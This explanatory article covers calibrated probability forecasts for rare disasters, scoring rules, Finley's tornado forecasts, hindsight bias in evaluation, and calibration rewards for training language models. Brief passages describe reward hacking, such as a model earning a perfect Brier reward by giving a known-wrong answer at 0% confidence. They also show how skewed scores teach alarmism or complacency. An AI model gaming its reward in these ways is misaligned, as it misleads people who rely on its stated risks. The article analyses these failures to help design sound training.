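# Training AI advisors to give calibrated warnings about rare, high-stakes events

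## What a calibrated warning is and why rare events make it hard to reward

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 1% chance that an epidemic reaches a given country within a year. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades, and doctors, insurers and health agencies rely on them too. More recently, people have begun asking large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, for forecasts of this kind. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys LLM systems that forecast in finance, weather, health, energy and business operations.

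An advisor that warns of epidemics, medical emergencies or catastrophes deals mostly with small probabilities, and their exact size matters. A precaution that is well worth its price at a 1% risk can be a waste of money at 0.1%, though most people would call both risks "very unlikely". Developers would like to train AI advisors to get these probabilities right, and the obvious way is to score each forecast against what happened and reward good scores. This is difficult for rare events, largely because of simple arithmetic.

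### What makes a probability right

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. If an advisor gives an epidemic a 1% chance and the epidemic comes, the advisor may have been mistaken or the country may have been unlucky. So statisticians judge many forecasts together. A forecaster is *calibrated* if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time.

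A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing. If 100 of 10,000 towns will have a dangerous flood this year, the *base rate*, the share of all cases considered in which the event happens, is 1%. A forecaster who gives every town 1% is perfectly calibrated but no help to any particular town. A better forecaster gives 8.2% to 1,000 towns by rivers and 0.2% to the other 9,000, and 82 of the river towns and 18 of the others flood. This forecaster is also calibrated, but has *discrimination* too, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not.

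A forecaster can also discriminate well without being calibrated. Multiplying the better forecaster's numbers by five, to 41% and 1%, would sort the towns just as well but overstate every risk fivefold. *Alarmism* is stating risks as higher than the evidence supports, and *complacency* is stating them as lower. Any measure based only on the ordering of cases will miss both.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is a common summary of calibration. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to sort the forecasts into bins, perhaps five percentage points wide, and average the gap between stated probability and observed frequency across the bins. ECE is a poor guide for rare events. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% fall into the same bin, and an advisor who gives 0.1% to every 1% risk has an ECE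 of 0.009, which would be excellent on ordinary questions, even though the advisor understates every risk tenfold.

### Scores that reward honesty

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to solve a practical problem at the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather, and some of them ended up "playing the system". Machine-learning researchers have a name for the same behavior, *reward hacking*: scoring well on a reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. Brier's remedy was to ask for probabilities and to penalize the squared error. For a stated probability x and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not,

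Brier score = (x − y)²

and lower is better. (Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his score ran from 0 to 2. The version now usual for yes-or-no events is half of that.)

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but states x. The expected score is then

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²
= (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), the uncertainty in the event itself. The other part, (x − p)², is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise, so the best policy is to state one's true belief. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives the best expected score to the forecaster's true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the first clear statement of the idea to John McCarthy in 1956.

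Brier scored ten actual rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone who couldn't tell the occasions apart would have done best by saying 30% every time, for a score of 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. In a series of 85 forecasts, he found that stated probabilities were related to observed frequencies but that the forecaster should adjust the scale, so the forecasts showed some discrimination but imperfect calibration.

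The other score that matters for rare events is the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

log score = y ln x + (1 − y) ln(1 − x)

A higher log score is better here, though many statisticians flip the sign. The log score is also strictly proper, but a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity for that question, compared with a bad but finite Brier score of 1. Their average log score then stays at minus infinity, however well they do on later questions. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example, from forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a slightly better average Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but their average log score was minus infinity.

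The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the log score because it implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously", a value judgment he found unacceptable. Taking those differences seriously seems to be part of the job for an advisor on catastrophes. But the log score is still awkward to train on, because carelessly giving zero probability to an event that then happens incurs an infinite penalty.

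The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) extends the Brier score to outcomes that are numbers, such as next month's case count, by adding up the Brier score over every threshold the number might cross. Under every proper rule, the true probabilities get the best expected score. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule affects training.

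### The probability and the decision to warn

Even with a good probability estimate, an advisor must still decide whether to warn. It can give a *false alarm*, which is a warning with no event, or make a *miss*, which is an event with no warning. The probability at which it should warn depends on how much harm each mistake does.

Medicine has a standard formula for this, due to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out for a doctor who must treat or not treat without further tests. Benefit is how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it. Harm is how much worse off a healthy patient is with the treatment than without it. Treating makes sense when p × benefit is larger than (1 − p) × harm, which is to say when p is above

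warning threshold = harm / (harm + benefit).

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. For catastrophes, the ratio can be much higher. Suppose a city can order emergency supplies against an epidemic. The order wastes $1 million if no epidemic comes and leaves the city $199 million better off if one does. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 199), or 0.5%. At a risk of 1%, the city should place the order, because the average gain is $1.99 million and the average loss is $0.99 million. At a risk of 0.1%, the average gain falls to about $0.2 million and the average loss is about $1 million, so the city should not place it.

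A city that follows this rule at 1% will give an unnecessary order 99 times out of 100, and it will still be right to follow the rule. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, also uses a 1% threshold. It issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 meters has more than that chance of hitting the Earth. According to IAWN's *2024 YR4* page, an asteroid of that name, roughly 60 meters across, rose above the threshold in late January 2025, with a possible impact date in December 2032. By the time of IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), on 24 February, further observations had lowered the probability to 0.004%. That drop is not a good reason to fault the astronomers. A 1% threshold makes sense when the immediate response takes little effort, and here the response was mostly to notify governments and keep observing. Evacuating a region would call for a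 much higher threshold.

Rarity also raises the share of warnings that are false, even when the forecaster's skill stays the same. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists under the World Meteorological Organization, illustrates the standard measures with an invented year of rain forecasts. The forecaster predicts rain on 78% of the rainy days and 15% of the dry ones, and about a third of the rain forecasts are false. For an event with a base rate of 1%, the same two rates would produce 78 hits and nearly 1,500 false alarms in 10,000 cases, so about 95% of the warnings would be false.

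The same group argues that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss has serious consequences, as with fog at airports, a view in tension with calibration. For a yes-or-no forecast this is sensible, and amounts to using a low threshold. For a stated probability it is risky, because the listener may already have a low threshold. If an advisor inflates 0.1% to 1% because epidemics are terrible, the city above places an order it should not place, because the harm of an epidemic has been counted twice. An AI advisor also answers many people without knowing how much a miss or a false alarm would harm each of them. Djulbegovic and colleagues extend the formula to patients' own values, and in their version a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has a threshold twice as high. One honest probability can serve all of these people, including those whom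 an inflated one would mislead.

People may not decide by this formula alone. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practicing physicians, case descriptions of a lung clot and of a leukemia. Fewer chose to treat as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts, but a model that added intuition and anticipated regret fitted their choices better than the formula alone. So readers may overreact or underreact to a correct probability, and an advisor's designers might reasonably worry about that. But this is a communication problem, and training the advisor to misstate the probability is a clumsy way to fix it.

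### How a score changes a language model

An LLM writes text in small pieces called tokens, picking each one at random according to probabilities that depend on the model's internal parameters. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces outputs and an algorithm changes the parameters to make the better-rewarded ones more likely. For forecasting, the trainer takes a question with a known outcome, ideally one the model has not seen, and has the model write several answers, each a stretch of reasoning that ends in a probability. A program scores each probability, often with the negative of the Brier score so that higher is better. The algorithm then makes the tokens in better-scored answers more likely and those in worse-scored answers less likely. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common method, judges each answer relative to the other answers to the same question. Over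 thousands of questions, these small adjustments change how the model reasons and what probabilities it gives. Nobody knows the correct probability for each question, so the trainer can score answers only against the outcome, recorded as 0 or 1.

Lee and colleagues report that training on prediction-market questions improved a 14-billion-parameter model's Brier score from 0.214 to 0.197, matching OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time. They also warn that, after enough passes through the data, such training can push a model's predictions toward 0% or 100%.

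### An advisor who says 1% and an advisor who says 0.1%

Suppose the true risk of an event is 1%, and advisor A estimates it at 1% while advisor B estimates it at 0.1%. If the city with the 0.5% threshold relies on B, it forgoes an average gain of $1 million each time such a question comes up. The figures below show how clearly the scores would identify A as the better advisor. They are a direct calculation from the two formulas, not a published result.

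| | A (1%) | B (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.9801 | 0.9980 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.009900 | 0.009981 |
| Log score if the event happens | −4.605 | −6.908 |
| Log score if it does not | −0.0101 | −0.0010 |
| Expected log score (higher is better) | −0.0560 | −0.0701 |

The expected gap in Brier score is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. That is less than a hundredth of A's Brier score, nearly all of which comes from the uncertainty in the event. The gap in log score is about 0.014, a quarter of A's log score.

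Small gaps are hard to detect because the scores vary with each outcome. This variation is usually measured by the standard error, the typical distance between an average over n questions and its long-run value, which is the standard deviation on a single question divided by √n. For the difference between A's and B's scores on one question, the standard deviation is about 0.0018 under the Brier score and 0.23 under the log score. For the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, a modest standard of proof, n must be at least (2 × standard deviation ÷ gap)². This requires roughly 2,000 questions under the Brier score, about 20 of which end in the event, and roughly 1,100 questions under the log score, with about 11 events.

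A health ministry that asked one such question a week would need 38 years to collect 2,000. The questions must also be independent, and warnings about disasters seldom are. For example, a hundred countries facing the same new virus provide far less evidence than a hundred separate outbreaks.

Smaller samples can easily reverse the ranking. In a set of 100 questions, the event has a 37% chance of never happening, in which case B beats A on both scores. If the event happens once in 200 questions, B beats A on the Brier score but loses on the log score.

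A result given by Dimitriadis and colleagues explains why the gap is so much fainter under Brier. The Brier score equals the average loss of decision-makers whose warning thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A and B lead to different decisions only for people whose thresholds lie between 0.1% and 1%, which is less than a hundredth of that range. The log score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and near 1, and a score can also be designed to favor low thresholds. For the opposite error, where the true risk is 0.1% and an advisor says 1%, the expected Brier penalty is again 0.000081, but the expected log penalty is only about 0.007, half of what it was for complacency.

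During training, B's answer earns the better Brier reward by about 0.0001 on the 99 questions out of 100 where the event does not happen. On the remaining question, A's answer earns the better reward by about 0.018, some 180 times as much. In the long run, the rare large push toward A's answer outweighs the many small pushes toward B's, as it must if the score is proper. But if a training set happens to contain no events, every push is toward zero.

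### Few outcomes, late outcomes, altered outcomes

The most basic problem is scarcity. Lee and colleagues give the example of presidential elections, which are inherently uncertain and happen only every four years, so a model sees few comparable cases. Xu and colleagues add that rewarding a single outcome may reward luck. One remedy is to replace the outcome with a *substitute label*, such as the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. Lee and colleagues reason that with only a handful of similar events, a market's estimate is likely to be closer to the true probability than the raw outcomes are, but that with many, the outcomes are more accurate because the market's errors do not average out as quickly. A model that learns only from market prices will also struggle to do better than the market.

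Delay is a separate problem that more data of the same kind does not solve. The asteroid was a lucky case because a few weeks of telescope observations settled the question, so nobody had to wait until 2032. Nothing comparable can show this year whether a 2% forecast of a catastrophe by 2050 was too high. Trainers who want to use such questions must reward something else in the meantime, such as agreement with other forecasters or consistency among the model's own answers. Any substitute can be wrong in ways that the eventual outcome would have exposed.

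Warnings can also change the outcome when people heed them. Xu and colleagues list this as an open problem for LLM forecasters, mainly in markets, where they note that existing evaluations have not yet established such effects. The mechanism is easier to see with safety warnings. If a hospital alert brings a doctor to the bedside in time and the patient recovers, the record contains a high stated risk and no emergency, just as it would after a false alarm. A model trained on enough of those records would learn to assign lower risks to the patients whom the alerts had helped most.

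## Tornado forecasts and hindsight: two ways of scoring that reward the wrong warnings

A badly chosen score can favor the wrong forecaster, even when outcomes are plentiful and arrive within hours. Meteorologists learned this in 1884 from the first serious attempt to forecast tornadoes in the United States, when the usual measure of success favored a forecaster who never warned. Judging forecasts only after a disaster instead favors a forecaster who always warns. Either mistake is easy to make when training or testing an AI advisor.

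### Finley's tornado forecasts

Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs the episode. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made experimental forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States from March to May 1884. Twice a day he studied the weather map and declared conditions in each district favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. He then counted these as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado". His monthly figures add up to the following totals:

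| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of his forecasts that were correct, which for the whole season was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy". Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

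Finley's tornado warnings lowered his percentage correct. Of the 100 warnings, 28 were right and 72 were wrong, so replacing them all with "no tornado" would have given him 44 more correct forecasts. Yet the warnings carried a lot of information. A tornado followed 28% of them, compared with 0.9% of the "no tornado" forecasts and a base rate of 1.8%. Percentage correct counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it rewards a warning only when the chance of a tornado is above 50%. Finley could hardly ever have been that sure of a tornado in a particular district on a particular afternoon.

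Finley conceded that his roughly 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

### The replies, and the thresholds hidden in them

Gilbert first left out the 2,680 easy successes and divided the hits by the number of times a tornado was forecast or observed. This gives 28 / (28 + 72 + 23), or 0.228. He then allowed for lucky hits. Someone who issued 100 warnings at random would expect to hit 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8 tornadoes, and subtracting these from the top and bottom of the fraction gives 0.216. Forecasters who always say "no tornado" or always say "tornado" get zero on this adjusted score.

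The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure that November. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he had warned anyway:

28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

Peirce thought of this as the record of an imaginary forecaster who is infallible 52.3% of the time and guesses at random the rest of the time. Constant forecasts again score zero.

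Finley's season thus scores 0.966, 0.216 or 0.523 depending on the measure, and the measures would also have encouraged him to warn at different probabilities. Under Peirce's, one more warning adds 1/51 to the score if a tornado comes and subtracts only 1/2,752 if none does. Warning therefore raises the expected score whenever the probability of a tornado is above 1.8%, the base rate, as if a miss were 54 times as bad as a false alarm. The same calculation for Gilbert's first ratio gives a threshold of about 18%. Given the same weather map, a forecaster who wanted a good score would have warned almost never under Finley's measure and very often under Peirce's.

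All of these thresholds were set without considering the purpose of a tornado warning. In an 1890 paper that Murphy quotes, Nichols argued that whether a warning is wise depends on "not simply the likelihood of the event but its relative importance". A probability too low for an ordinary rain forecast might justify a tornado warning. Nichols also thought forecasts would be more useful if they conveyed how likely the event was.

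### Letting Finley say 28%

Forecasters in the 1880s did not yet use numerical probabilities. The earliest published ones Murphy knows of date from 1906. He also finds no sign that anyone in the 1880s asked how a measure might influence what forecasters chose to say. Brier took up that question in 1950, when he proposed his probability score. The US National Weather Service later adopted a slightly modified version of the score as its measure for rain probabilities, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988).

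Finley's table shows the effect of the change. The scores below are calculated directly from his counts, using the yes-or-no form of the Brier score, for which lower is better.

| Stated probability of a tornado | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% after "tornado", 0% after "no tornado" | 0.0339 |
| 0% every time | 0.0182 |
| 1.8% every time | 0.0179 |
| 28% after "tornado", 0.9% after "no tornado" | 0.0153 |

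If Finley's forecasts are scored as certainties, he still does worse than a forecaster who never warns. If he instead states how often tornadoes followed each of his two kinds of forecast, he beats that forecaster and scores 14% better than someone who knew only the base rate. This score is somewhat generous, because nobody could have known those frequencies until the season was over. Still, stating probabilities means he no longer has to choose between warning and not warning, and each listener can decide how high a probability must be before they act.

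However, forecasts of 0% and 1.8% differ by only 0.0003 in Brier score. The log score would rule out the forecaster who said 0% as soon as a tornado occurred, because the penalty for giving 0% to an event that happens is infinite.

### Judging only the disasters

Days without tornadoes dominated Finley's score. It may seem natural to discard such days and judge forecasters only on the disasters, as newspapers often do after crashes and hurricanes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines about economists who "predicted" the 2008 financial crisis and weather services that failed to predict a storm. Its gravest example is the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter over the failure to warn the public. An appeals court acquitted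 the scientists and reduced the official's sentence, and Italy's Supreme Court upheld both decisions in 2015.

If a test of yes-or-no forecasts consists only of past epidemics, an advisor who says 100% to every question gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while an advisor who correctly gave each epidemic a 1% chance gets 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. A developer who builds a test from famous disasters and leaves out the many similar situations in which no disaster followed would therefore be rewarding alarmism.

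The effect is less obvious for numerical outcomes, so Lerch and colleagues demonstrate it with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a signal, which a good forecaster can know in advance, and noise, which nobody can. The signal accounts for a third of the variance, and the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The simulation compares three forecasters. The "perfect" forecaster knows the signal and describes the noise correctly. The "unconditional" forecaster ignores the signal and always gives the overall distribution, like someone who knows only the base rate. The "extremist" knows the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

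Lerch and colleagues score the forecasts in several ways, including the CRPS, which for a numerical outcome y is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome will be z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was z or less and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for one threshold z. The table gives average scores over all 10,000 simulated cases and over only those with outcomes above 1.64, which are the largest 5%. Lower scores are better.

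| Forecaster | Absolute error, all cases | Absolute error, largest 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst over all cases but ranks first on the largest 5%. The log score shows the same reversal.

The extremist can score better on extreme outcomes because these usually need both a high signal and a lot of luck, and an honest forecast includes only the signal. When the outcome is 2.1, the perfect forecaster's central estimate is 0.7 on average, which is 1.4 too low, while the extremist's is 3.2, which is only 1.1 too high. The perfect forecaster could not have known which cases would be lucky. When the signal is strong and the noise is weak, the extremist scores worse even on extreme outcomes, so the problem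 is worst when outcomes are hardest to predict. Lerch and colleagues name economics and earthquakes as likely examples.

A general result, which they take from earlier work by Gneiting and Ranjan, gives the best strategy for a forecaster who faces such a test. Suppose g(y) is the true probability density, and someone multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. The forecast with the best expected score is then no longer g but

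f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz.

If the weight is 1 for disasters and 0 for everything else, f is the true distribution with every harmless outcome deleted. Multiplying a proper score by this weight makes it improper, because a forecaster who believes that a disaster has a 5% chance gets the best expected score by reporting that it is certain.

Sorting cases by the forecast avoids the trouble that comes from sorting them by what happened. An examiner can collect every case where an advisor said 2% and check how often the event followed, because a calibrated advisor passes that test.

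### American growth and inflation

Lerch and colleagues then look for the same reversal in real data: quarterly US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. They compare four statistical models. The simplest, an autoregression, predicts a series from its own recent values. A vector autoregression does the same for growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates together. Each also comes in a flexible version, whose coefficients and volatility can drift over time. The CRPS for inflation forecasts one quarter ahead was:

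| Model | All quarters | High-inflation quarters only |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.167 | 0.214 |
| Flexible autoregression | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.170 | 0.203 |
| Flexible vector autoregression | 0.162 | 0.302 |

The model with the worst score over all quarters has the best score in the high-inflation ones, and the model with the best overall score falls to third. For growth, the flexible autoregression again has the best score over all quarters, but it scores worse than the simple one in quarters with little or no growth. The gap is slight one quarter ahead (0.659 against 0.654) but larger four quarters ahead (0.970 against 0.870).

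Each set of extreme quarters is only about a tenth of the data, or some 11 quarters, so chance may account for part of the reshuffling. Another result is harder to attribute to bad luck with one model, because all four share it. Judged on high-inflation quarters alone, they appear to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter. Over all quarters, every model does better at the shorter range, as one would expect.

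Lerch and colleagues cite other researchers who found the pattern in human forecasters. Denrell and Fang studied the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists and found that those who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. Philip Tetlock found that the political experts who got the most media attention were less accurate.

### Keeping every case and weighting the thresholds

A developer may still care more about a forecast of 100,000 cases than one of 100. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* allows for this without making the score improper:

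weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The weight now depends on the threshold z, which is fixed in advance, instead of the outcome y. Suppose w is 1 above 10,000 cases and 0 below, and the month turns out to be quiet, with 500 cases. An alarmist who gave a 40% chance of more than 10,000 cases receives a Brier penalty of 0.16 at that threshold and further penalties at higher ones. An advisor who gave 2% receives a penalty of 0.0004 at the same threshold. Hindsight scoring would have excluded the month, so the alarmist would have received no penalty.

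In the simulation, weighting the thresholds above 1.64 restores the correct ranking, with scores of 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. In the economic data, it ranks the flexible autoregression first in most comparisons. So the weighted score is a reasonable choice when large outcomes matter most, but it does not make up for having few of them. The perfect and unconditional forecasters' scores differ by only 0.001, and in the economic data the statistical evidence for differences between models was generally weaker than with the ordinary CRPS.

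Lerch and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. When one of two candidate distributions is the true one, the most powerful test between them compares the probabilities each assigns to all the data. This is nearly the same as comparing their total log scores, so a score that ignores ordinary outcomes discards evidence. They therefore mainly advise scoring every available case, and they see weighting as mostly an aid to interpretation.

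Weighting can even bring back Finley's problem. In another of their simulations, the true distribution has a heavy upper tail, meaning that very large outcomes are fairly common. One forecaster gives the tail half the extra weight it should have, another gives it none, and each test uses 100 outcomes. As the threshold rises, tests based on the weighted CRPS increasingly favor the forecaster who left out the heavy tail. When no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the weighted score only penalizes the probability a forecaster gave to the region above it, so the forecaster who gave that region less probability wins. A trainer who raises the threshold to focus on catastrophes may end up with a data set that contains none, and every reward would then push the model toward giving catastrophes zero probability.

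### The limits of any score in the tail

Even unlimited data would leave a further problem, which Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) write in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail behavior, and that using a whole collection of scores does not help. This is consistent with strict propriety, under which the true distribution always has the best expected score, because its advantage can be arbitrarily small even when the other forecast's tail is badly wrong.

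In a constructed example, a region's yearly flood losses, in billions of dollars, follow one of two distributions. With 99% probability they follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, whose chance of exceeding x is e^(−x). With 1% probability they follow a heavier-tailed distribution, whose chance of exceeding x is 1/(1 + x)². A forecaster who overlooks the second distribution puts the chance of losses above $20 billion at 1 in 485 million. The true chance is about 1 in 44,000, some 11,000 times as high. Yet the forecaster's expected CRPS is only 0.0000026 worse than that of the true forecast, on a score of about 0.5. Making the second distribution rarer shrinks this gap further, but the factor by which the forecaster underestimates the risk still grows without limit as the loss threshold rises.

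The theorem is about the shape of the far end of a distribution. Yes-or-no forecasts with a fixed threshold, such as whether losses will exceed $5 billion, can still be scored if there are enough cases. The theorem matters when an advisor that has done well on ordinary floods gives a probability for a flood larger than any on record.

Allen and colleagues propose a separate check, *tail calibration*, which has two parts. Both use a high threshold, say 100 millimeters of rain in a day. The first part, *occurrence*, compares how often rainfall exceeded the threshold with the average probability that the forecasts gave to exceeding it. The ratio should be close to 1. The second part, *severity*, uses only the days that exceeded the threshold. For each one, the examiner takes the part of the forecast distribution above 100 millimeters and finds what share of it lies below the amount that fell.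 Over many such days, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the forecasts have understated how bad an extreme day can be. Formally, both conditions must hold in the limit as the threshold rises toward the largest possible outcome.

Checking severity alone would repeat the mistake of hindsight, since it uses only the extreme cases. A forecaster who overstates the chance of every extreme tenfold but describes the sizes correctly would pass. The occurrence check catches this error because it includes the quiet days, but it is not enough alone either. Allen and colleagues describe a "misinformed" forecaster whose risk levels are right on average but unrelated to the cases they are assigned to. This forecaster predicts the right number of extremes overall but badly understates their severity, because most extremes come from the truly dangerous cases, which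 the forecaster has usually taken for milder ones.

Ordinary calibration does not generally guarantee tail calibration, so an advisor could pass the usual tests and still fail the tail check. The tail check can also miss errors that cancel out. In one constructed example, a forecaster who is randomly too high or too low still passes the version of the check that pools all cases. The check also needs some outcomes above the threshold, and it diagnoses a forecaster's errors without producing a single reward to train on.

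### Ranking tails with insurance claims

Actuaries need to choose between models of very large claims. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) offers a partial way around the theorem. The method keeps only the largest observations, divides each by a high threshold, and scores the resulting ratios. For heavy-tailed data, these ratios approach a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an outcome above the threshold exceeds x times the threshold is x^(−1/γ). The *tail index*, γ, measures how heavy the tail is. With γ = 1, losses twice as large are half as common, and with γ = 0.5 they are a quarter as common. As the dataset grows, the threshold rises too, so the score comes to depend only on the tail index.

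The method works but needs a lot of data. In simulations with a true index of 1 and rival values of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, samples of 1,000 were too small to give reliable results. With 100,000 observations, the log score identified the true value in all 100 runs for one family of distributions, but for another family it did so consistently only far out in the tail.

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger also apply the method to 1,340 American car-injury claims, where indices of 0.8 and 1 tie for first place. The tie leaves the risk of very large claims uncertain. Under an index of 1, about 1% of the claims above the threshold would be more than 100 times the threshold, compared with 0.3% under an index of 0.8. The average claim is finite only if the index is below 1.

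The method has two further drawbacks for training an advisor. It ranks descriptions of how severe extremes are once they occur, so it still needs a separate check on how often they occur. Its theory also assumes that all the observations come from one distribution, whereas an advisor gives a different forecast for each country or patient. The method still worked in tests where the scale of the data varied from case to case, but the tail index stayed the same throughout.

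### Blame for warnings about unlikely events

Someone may be right to warn of a danger that has a 5% chance of happening, but the danger will probably not occur, and others may then judge the warner by that result. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants to test whether this deters people from giving warnings.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined being biological risk experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. The virus would kill millions without the vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never came. Even if the virus would kill only two million people, the vaccine would save 100,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each. Half of the participants were told that their names would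 be public, and half that they would stay anonymous. Both groups were told that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average willingness to warn was 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame was 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

The difference in willingness is moderate, and participants were responding to an imaginary situation. Another of the studies links the reluctance more closely to low probability by comparing a storm that had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people with one that had a 99% chance of killing one million, which makes the expected deaths about equal. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when warning of the unlikely storm. Their fear had some basis, since people, including judges and lawyers, rated a warning as less justified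 when the danger did not occur. Warners who had stated how unlikely the event was received less blame, which is one reason to give listeners a number.

Developers often train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters blame a chatbot for warnings that don't come true, as they blame a human expert, this training could teach it to keep quiet about small risks. This is an inference, because Caviola and colleagues studied people and trained no models. It is also uncertain which way raters would lean. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026), participants put a price on warning signals of varying accuracy. When the event was unlikely, they did not lower their offers enough to reflect the cost of additional false alarms. Raters like these might let a chatbot warn too often.

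## Five scoring rules as rewards for one language model

A developer can keep raters' reactions out of training by rewarding a model only for outcomes. The most common reward of this kind is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt earns nothing, so models learn to sound sure. Adding a proper scoring rule to the reward corrects much of this. But there are many proper scoring rules, and a 2026 experiment found that five of them produced noticeably different forecasters, even though all five have the same ideal answer.

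### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence, q, that the answer is right. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

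Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the log score would reintroduce this problem. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. An honest answer would need to be about 65% likely to be right to match that. The log score remains usable for forecasting events such as epidemics, because someone else chooses the question and the forecaster cannot substitute one with a known answer.

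Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03. On mathematics problems, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

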